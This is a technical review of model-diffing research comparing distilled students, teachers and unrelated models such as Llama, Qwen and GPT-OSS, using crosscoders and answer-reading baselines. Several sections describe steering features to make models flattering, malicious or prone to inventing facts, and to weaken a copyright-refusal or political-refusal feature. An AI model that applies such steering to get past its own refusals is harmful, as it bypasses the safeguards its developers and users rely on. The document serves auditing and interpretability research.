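| Teacher | Student accuracy, before and after | Teacher accuracy | Gap closed | Teacher's own features | Features whose firing rate changed by under 20% |
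|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 41.6% to 56.6% | 60.5% | 80% | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 41.6% to 49.4% | 71.1% | 26% | 42 | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.6% to 43.5% | 62.0% | 9% | 30 | 99.4% |

The last column covers about 15,000 frequently used features per crosscoder. No feature appeared or disappeared, and the later student had no features of its own. The larger teachers' own features did not become shared. The student's share of those features' decoder norm was 0.19 before and after training.

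Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation changes how the student uses features it already shares with the teacher and does not add new ones. Their evidence supports the first half of this claim better than the second. The JustRL teacher had no features of its own to pass on, and the student of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B barely changed. The Skywork teacher is therefore the main test of whether a teacher's features transfer, and its student closed only a quarter of the gap.

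The crosscoder could also have missed a new feature. It explained about 81% of the variance in the students' activations, so the feature could lie in the remaining 19%, and crosscoders tend to neglect features exclusive to one model. A diff-SAE trained on the two checkpoints would be a good second check.

On an average token, 8–12% of the active features differed between the two checkpoints, even though each feature's overall firing rate hardly changed. The changes were most noticeable at words that steer an argument. After training with the JustRL teacher, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. In the teacher itself, these features fired 34% less often and 52% more often than in the original student.

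### Testing whether the reweighting matters

Yu and colleagues also tested whether such changes affect accuracy. Developers often warm up a student by fine-tuning it on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues did this for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The warm-up used only 704 examples and added no features in the crosscoder, but it raised the share of the gap that the student eventually closed from 30% to 46%.

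They then measured how the warm-up had changed each feature's strength, and added that change to the activations of a student that had skipped the warm-up. This raised the student's accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had received the warm-up. Removing the change from the student that had received the warm-up lowered its accuracy to 19.2%. Neither effect appeared when they assigned the same changes to the wrong features.

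This is close to the repair test suggested earlier for quantized models, and it works for the same reason. All the students started from one checkpoint, so a direction measured in one has the same meaning in the others. The effect on accuracy is still uncertain because the tests contained only 100 problems, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0 points.

### R1's students compared with Qwen

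*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) also studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, along with the 7B and 14B versions. These models were distilled from R1, but Baek and Tegmark compared each one with a Qwen base model. They don't name the exact Qwen checkpoints, so some of the differences may come from Qwen's own mathematics training rather than from distillation.

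The crosscoders had 32,768 features and used the middle layer of each model. Most features were shared. Among those that looked exclusive to the students, some activated on text expressing doubt about the model's own reasoning, often at the word "Wait", and others on text verifying a calculation. The 14B student appeared to have more exclusive features than the smaller ones.

Some of these features clearly affect the students' behaviour. Adding the direction of one feature made a student reason at great length about "What is 5-1?", while adding another made its reasoning short and direct. It is less certain whether the features are new. Baek and Tegmark used the L1 penalty, which can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it isn't. They also removed reasoning features and found that the students' scores for words such as "Wait" dropped while the base models' scores hardly changed.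 But they removed only features with larger decoder directions in the student, so the removal was likely to affect the student more anyway.

Baek and Tegmark found new reasoning features in R1-distilled models and Yu and colleagues found none, but these results don't necessarily conflict because the two studies examined different stages of training. Baek and Tegmark studied the much longer fine-tuning that turned Qwen into a reasoning model, while Yu and colleagues started from the resulting model and made 279 small updates. The studies also used different sparsity penalties, so researchers would need to apply one method to both stages to tell how much the amount of training matters.

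These students presumably inherited Qwen's coordinates, so latent scaling could show which features that seemed exclusive to the students were already in Qwen. The same check doesn't work for R1, because the students don't share its coordinates.

### BERT, Llama and an alignment score

Haskins and Adams extended their comparison to two other teacher-student pairs. The first was Llama-3.1-8B and the Minitron model that keeps half of its blocks, so the student has the same width as its teacher and starts from the weights in those blocks. The second was Google's BERT and DistilBERT, which has half as many blocks. They describe the data and losses used to train DistilBERT but not its starting weights.

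The experiments measured the average loss of performance on the number task when one attention head or MLP was switched off at a time. This method doesn't require the base model and its derivative to share weight coordinates.

| Pair | Average drop, teacher | Average drop, student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron | 0.84% | 2.20% | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 4.0 |
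| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% | 2.7 |

Haskins and Adams conclude that students depend more heavily on individual components and are therefore less robust. But each student has half as many components as its teacher, so the average drop would double even if every component contributed equally. Only an increase beyond double suggests that distillation concentrated an ability in fewer places, and for Llama and BERT that excess is moderate.

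They also propose an alignment score for a teacher and a student:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c,\,c') \in M} S(c, c')\,\big(1 - |I(c) - I'(c')|\big).$$

$M$ is a list of matched components, $S$ is their similarity, and $I$ and $I'$ are their influence on the task in the two models, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For attention heads, $S$ is the cosine similarity computed directly between activations, and for MLPs it is computed directly between the main directions of the activations. As defined, the score requires the two models to share axes.

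This is reasonable for DistilGPT-2. The directions of its MLP 4, for instance, have average similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 with those of GPT-2's MLPs 9 and 10. If the two models' axes were unrelated, the expected similarity at this width would be about 0.03. Haskins and Adams interpret this as a sign that the student merged the two MLPs into one.

But GPT-2 also scored 0.765 against DistilBERT, which is neither its student nor a copy of it. The influence factor can't exceed 1, so the average cosine similarity must have been at least 0.765. Raw activations in unrelated axes should be far less similar. Perhaps the calculation used something that doesn't depend on the axes, such as attention patterns, or some shared structure raises all the scores. Until the reason is clear, a high score isn't good evidence that two models compute a task in the same way. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.918 on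 the name task even though DistilGPT-2 gets it wrong.

### Losses that tie the axes together

A student can get the teacher's axes from something other than its starting weights. In *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations*, Aguilar, Ling and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a student can match a teacher's output probabilities and still have very different internals. They trained six-block BERT students whose blocks started as copies of blocks 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 of the original BERT. The teacher was fine-tuned from the same BERT, so teacher and student were siblings.

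The experiments also tested two additional losses. One matched the student's attention patterns to the teacher's in corresponding blocks, and the other rewarded cosine similarity between their activations at a special summary token, which penalizes any rotation of the student's axes relative to the teacher's. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 62.5% with output probabilities alone, 67.2% with the attention loss, and 57.0% with the cosine loss. The cosine loss helped on the three other tasks, but less than the attention loss. Tying a student's axes to its teacher's makes later diffs easier, but it may not be the best way to improve the student.

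In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) reject direct cosine similarity between different networks because the axes are arbitrary and the widths can differ. Their students were existing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and their teacher had 8 billion. They paired student and teacher attention heads whose removal hurt performance by similar amounts, then trained the students to increase the CKA between paired heads.

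On a task of remembering which object is in which box, the 3B student's accuracy rose from 72% to 82%, compared with 78% after standard fine-tuning on the teacher's labels. With randomly paired heads it fell to 63%, so the choice of pairs mattered. Because rotations don't change CKA, this training doesn't push the student toward the teacher's axes. A researcher would still need a stitching map to subtract one model's activations from the other's.

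### The missing experiment

None of these studies makes a feature-by-feature comparison of a teacher and a student that has a different architecture and started from random weights. A brief search found no such study of language models. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried their crosscoder on released models that were not teacher and student.

Two studies come close to testing model diffing on distilled students. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compares the features of classifiers trained with and without a teacher. On average, an input activated about 71 features in the models trained without a teacher, 60 in the students and 59 in the teacher. Such counts can be compared across any architectures, but similar totals don't show that the student and teacher use the same features.

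*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a small experiment that trains student MLPs to imitate a single teacher MLP. The student receives the teacher's inputs and is trained to produce its outputs, so the two share input and output axes, and only the order of the hidden neurons is unknown. One can then match neurons by the directions of their input and output weights. Even a student as wide as the teacher did not learn all of the teacher's neurons. A copy of the teacher would have matched perfectly from the start, so the student presumably began from different weights. If imitation doesn't reproduce one layer's neurons under these favourable conditions, there is little reason to expect it to reproduce the coordinates of a whole network.

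A fuller test would be to train two students with the same data, losses and architecture, one starting from the teacher's weights and the other from random weights. If their outputs were equally close to the teacher's, a crosscoder could show whether they had also learned the same features. Direct subtraction should work only for the student that started from the teacher's weights.

The studies so far already differ in what they allow:

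| Study | Compared with the student | Student's starting weights | Does subtraction apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faumi and Sumanathilaka | Teacher, GPT-2 | Every other block of the teacher | Yes, after matching blocks |
| Haskins and Adams, Minitron | Teacher, Llama-3.1-8B | Half of the teacher's blocks | Yes, after matching blocks |
| Yu and colleagues | The student before training | The same checkpoint | Yes |
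| Yu and colleagues | 7B teachers | A narrower Qwen model | No |
| Baek and Tegmark | Qwen base model | That model or a close relative | Yes |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Teacher, Llama 8B | Smaller Llama models | No |

Researchers can usually use a student's starting checkpoint to tell whether subtraction applies, but not the label "distilled", which covers all of these students. The main exception is a student trained with a loss that ties its activations directly to the teacher's. The same student can allow subtraction from one parent but not from the other.

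## Comparisons of released models with different architectures

A comparison of two released language models depends on indirect checks because, unlike the synthetic test of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, it has no list of correct answers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair have separate origins, so subtracting their activations would be meaningless, even for the first pair, whose residual streams are both 4,096 numbers wide. The second pair's residual streams also differ in width, with 2,880 numbers for GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 for the DeepSeek model.

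The DeepSeek model is a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 by training it on R1's output, but the comparison pairs it with GPT-OSS-20B. Neither comparison pairs a student with its own teacher, so the results show what learned alignment can do for unrelated models but provide little evidence about distillation.

For each pair of models, the researchers trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations, half from web pages and half from chat logs. Where the two tokenizers split a word differently, they paired the last tokens of the matching stretches of text. On Llama and Qwen, the crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance, so it could have missed differences in the remaining 18%. Barez and colleagues raise the faithfulness of such decompositions as a concern for all dictionary-based diffing.

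### Moving a persona from Llama to Qwen

One check concerns the shared features. If the crosscoder has paired Llama's directions with the right ones in Qwen, it should be able to translate a steering vector. Jiralerspong and Bricken took three "persona vectors", which make Llama flattering, malicious or prone to inventing facts. They derived these from Llama's activations without using the crosscoder, then translated each vector $v$ as follows:

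1. Compute the cosine similarity $w_i$ between $v$ and the Llama direction $d_i$ of every shared feature, and keep the ten features with the highest values.
2. Average the Qwen directions $d'_i$ of those ten features, weighted by similarity:

$$v' = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d'_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

3. Rescale $v'$ to the length of $v$.

In the published examples, the translated vectors had the intended effects. One made Qwen excessively flattering, and another made it invent Nobel Prize winners. The malicious vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, which are different effects but the same kind of change.

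No single feature matched a persona closely; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38, for flattery. If the ten flattery directions were perpendicular to each other, their weighted sum would have a similarity of about 0.79 with the original vector, and any overlap between them would lower that figure. The translation is therefore approximate even within Llama, before any transfer to another model.

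Jiralerspong and Bricken call the result strong evidence of a meaningful alignment, but it consists of example answers rather than scores. The features behind the fact-inventing vector are also a strange set, including formal writing, legal language, numbered lists and colons in structured data. Together they may create a confident tone that encourages invention. Alternatively, many vectors of that length might make an 8-billion-parameter model invent a prize winner. Steering Qwen with ten randomly chosen shared features would test this.

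### The exclusivity score

The persona test leaves out the exclusive features, which are the ones an auditor cares about. For these, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate stitching map between the two models, using the method of Chen and colleagues, and scored each feature in four steps:

1. Carry the feature's direction $d$ from its own model into the other with the map, $d' = Md + m$.
2. Steer the first model with $d$ and the second with $d'$, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "Tell me something".
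3. Have a judge, Claude Opus 4.1, rate the similarity of the two steered behaviours from 1 to 5.
4. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the behaviour did not carry over. For example, a feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the mapped direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A feature for legal language scored 1 because it made both models fixate on the word "problem".

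Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 features of each kind and scored those with a clear steering effect. Scores for the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features clustered at 5. For an ordinary crosscoder, they took the 500 features with the most one-sided decoder norms for each model, and many more of these scored 1. The two designs' shared features scored almost identically. They call these results "some evidence" that the dedicated design isolates exclusive features better, which seems about right.

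A high score can also result from a poor map. Chen and colleagues' maps failed for some steering vectors even between two Gemma models. Llama and Qwen come from different developers, so such failures are probably at least as common between them.

The offset $m$ in step 1 may be another source of inflated scores. Steering with strength $s$ changes an activation from $h$ to $h + sd$, and the map turns this change into

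$$T(h + sd) - T(h) = sMd.$$

The offset $m$ cancels, so the counterpart of $d$ is $Md$. If the code follows the published formula, every mapped direction also includes $m$, which is unrelated to the feature. In three of the five published examples, strong steering made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", regardless of the feature's topic. Including $m$ could cause this, but so could heavy steering in any direction. Repeating the scoring without $m$ would show which explanation is right.

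### Political alignment, American exceptionalism and copyright

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature exclusive to Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and criticism of China's foreign lending as a "debt trap".

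Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect.

GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. When the researchers weakened it, the model tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though in most such cases it invented text instead of reciting the original. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. The feature therefore controls the refusal and doesn't give access to memorized lyrics. Another feature made the model introduce itself as ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model had its own CCP alignment feature.

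All of these features had an exclusivity score of 5. In another test with 30 prompts per feature, steering with the CCP and American exceptionalism features strongly affected the model each came from but barely affected the other model in the pair. A dedicated feature has no direction in the other model, however, so steering that model presumably relied on the stitching map again.

A steering strength of 1 adds a feature at the highest level it reached in the training text. For a question about 4 June 1989, a strength of −1.5 was enough to turn Qwen's refusal into an answer, which suggests that the feature plays a part in ordinary refusals. The American exceptionalism feature made Llama talk about the United States when asked to describe China, India or Italy, but at strengths of 4, 10 and 5. Jiralerspong and Bricken take this as a sign that the feature is specific to the United States. They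 may be right, but steering a feature at four to ten times its maximum in the training text is weak evidence of what it does in normal use.

They also count the DeepSeek result as a replication in a separate Chinese model, and Anthropic says in its summary that the result confirms the method's consistency across models. But DeepSeek built its student on Qwen3, so the two models are not independent and may both have inherited the feature from the same weights. Because the models probably share coordinates, one could test this by computing the cosine similarity between the directions of their CCP features at the same layer. A high value would suggest common inheritance.

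None of this shows where the behaviours came from. Anthropic notes that developers may have trained them in deliberately, or they may have emerged from the training data.

### How often the features came back

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the dedicated crosscoder on Llama and Qwen five times. The percentages in the table are the share of the dictionary they reserved for each model.

| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
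|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | Found | No | Found |
| "Debt trap" lending | No | Found | Found | No | Found |
| Hong Kong | No | No | Found | No | Found |
| Taiwan | No | No | Found | Found | No |
| South China Sea | No | No | No | Found | No |

Anthropic summarizes this as five out of five for CCP alignment and four out of five for American exceptionalism, but those totals combine changes of seed with changes of partition size. With the partition fixed at 5%, the counts are three out of three and two out of three.

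The matches are also fairly loose. In the 3% run, the feature counted as American exceptionalism is labeled as political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics or achievements. In the second 5% run, the feature counted as CCP alignment is labeled as authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones. Steering with each run's version of a feature would be a stricter test than comparing labels.

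An ordinary crosscoder trained once on the same pair also learned a version of the CCP feature, but the feature ranked only 1,898th by how one-sided its decoder norms were. An auditor who reviewed only the top thousand would have missed it. The ordinary crosscoder did not learn the American exceptionalism feature, but neither did one of the dedicated runs, so a single run is weak evidence about whether ordinary crosscoders can learn it.

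These repeats don't cover GPT-OSS-20B, so they can't show how reliably the copyright feature recurs. This gap is significant because the copyright feature was the only behavioural difference the researchers did not anticipate. They had expected the political features because of earlier work on topics that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss.

### Most exclusive features are not behavioural differences

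Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features identified as exclusive to one model do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They reserved about 6,550 feature slots for each model and filtered the resulting features automatically. A feature counted as interpretable if a judge could use its label to pick out the texts that activate it, and Claude flagged features whose labels suggested something harmful or otherwise important.

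| Model | Features in use | Interpretable | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 |

That leaves 1,063 flagged features, of which the main results describe eight. Most of the others concern general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many are flagged in both models. For example, Llama and Qwen each have a supposedly exclusive feature for hacking techniques and another for attempts to bypass safety training, although they refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that these may be false positives, or that the two models implement the same behaviour differently.

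The exclusivity score doesn't remove such cases. A random sample of features with a perfect score of 5 includes features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Qwen can write about hiking trails, so Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" narrowly, to mean that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. The other model may still have the concept.

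The number of exclusive features isn't informative either, because the researchers choose it before training. In the second pair, the crosscoder used more than 99% of the places reserved for these features. Chaudhari and colleagues found that their dense model had more features of its own than their mixture of experts. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture of experts, with its dense partner can't test that finding, because the crosscoder reserves the same number of exclusive features for each model.

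One way to check an exclusive partition is to train a separate dictionary on each model and look for the same features there. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) does this for two image models, DINO and CLIP, using blocks of several directions instead of single features. It matches blocks by when they fire, so the matching doesn't depend on either model's axes. The dedicated crosscoder recovered 82% of DINO's blocks but only 53% of CLIP's. Of the recovered DINO blocks, 73% were in the DINO-only partition, while 62% of the recovered CLIP blocks were in the shared one.

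The analysis does not settle whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or just harder to recover. The same check on Llama and Qwen could show whether an SAE trained on Llama alone has a feature that fires on the same passages as Qwen's "exclusive" CCP feature. If it did, the difference would be in how Llama uses the concept.

The dedicated crosscoder had struggled on pairs of base and fine-tuned models, where Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered what earlier researchers call "mirror features". *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) provides more data on such a pair, a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. In a two-dimensional plot of decoder directions, the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features formed separate clusters, while an ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided features mixed with the shared ones.

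This separation made no clear difference to behaviour. When the tuned model ran on the crosscoder's reconstructions, its rate of correct tool use rose by 30.5 percentage points with the dedicated design and 32.9 with the ordinary one. In the base model, the gains were 6.1 and 8.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant across 48 crosscoders (p = 0.12).

### Comparing answers without the internals

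Crosscoders require a lot of work to produce results. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end GPUs to collect activations, another day on one GPU for each training run, and about 500,000 Claude queries per experiment to label features. They also needed both models' weights. Having a language model read both models' answers and list the differences is much simpler.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested an improved version of this idea. They collected answers from both models to 1,000 real user prompts. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. The pipeline then clustered similar differences and summarized each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

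The study compared this baseline with a method that passed both sets of answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and applied an SAE to that model's activations. Features that fired more often on one set of answers became hypotheses about how the models differ. This method did not use a crosscoder or read the internals of the models under comparison. Because both methods use only the text of the answers, the study can't show that reading answers works as well as reading internals.

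To score a hypothesis $h$, a judge saw both models' answers to 500 new prompts. Its verdict $J$ was 1 if the behaviour was present and pointed to the right model, −1 if it pointed to the wrong one, and 0 if it was absent or equal in both. This gives a frequency and an accuracy:

$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i = 1\}|}{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}.$$

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to $f \cdot (2\,\mathrm{acc} - 1)$. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the model scores 0.1, but so does one that appears every time and is right only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore report frequency and accuracy separately. Three other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5. The last metric, the acceptance rate, is the share of hypotheses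 that the judge confirmed on the original prompts.

| Models compared | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter answers, invented facts | Harmful advice, aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma-2-9b-it and a copy fine-tuned to assume that the user is female | Missed the assumption; found shorter, repetitive answers and invented facts | Missed the assumption; found shorter, repetitive answers |
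| Stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the preview | More table symbols, headings and mathematical notation in the preview |

Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. The method's hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, while the closest SAE hypothesis had an accuracy of 96.5% and a frequency of 17.2%. For Gemini, a manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had increased from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

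Kempf and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform comparably in accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but that the language-model method gives more abstract descriptions. Its average abstraction ratings ranged from 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. It also usually had a higher acceptance rate. On the two fine-tuned pairs, both methods averaged above 87% accuracy.

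On the Gemini pair, the SAE method was more accurate, at 72.3% against 63.4%. This was the only comparison without planted behaviour, so it most closely resembles an ordinary check of a new release. Neither method's findings were very interesting on average, with ratings between 1.8 and 2.7. Each pair consisted of two versions of one model, so the baseline has not been tested on a pair like Llama and Qwen, although its design does not rule this out.

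### Behaviour that the prompts don't elicit

The main objection to this approach is that comparing outputs can reveal only behaviour that the prompts elicit. In the Gemma pair, for example, the fine-tuned model did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to showing this. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, with no significant difference between the two. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

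No method could have reliably found the planted assumption from those answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the internals plausibly could have revealed it, but they did not test this. For models with shared axes, the better evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, whose auditing agent did far better with activation differences than with questions alone.

Crosscoders also depend on the text they are trained on, since they can't learn a feature that nothing in that text activates. But the feature doesn't have to change the model's answer. For example, a crosscoder could detect that a model represents the user as female on a prompt about travel, even if the model never mentions it.

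The features from the cross-architecture comparisons don't yet demonstrate this advantage. Censorship in Chinese models was already known from their answers. The copyright feature fired most strongly on text in which an assistant declines to reproduce material such as song lyrics, so a few requests for lyrics would probably have exposed the difference between GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model. The crosscoder's contribution was a direction that researchers could use to turn the refusals on and off.

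A direct comparison of the crosscoder and the answer-reading baseline would require a hidden behaviour that rarely affects answers. One could fine-tune Qwen3-8B to assume its user is female, then compare it with Llama using both methods on the same prompts. If only the crosscoder detected the assumption, that would be good evidence that learned alignment is worthwhile.
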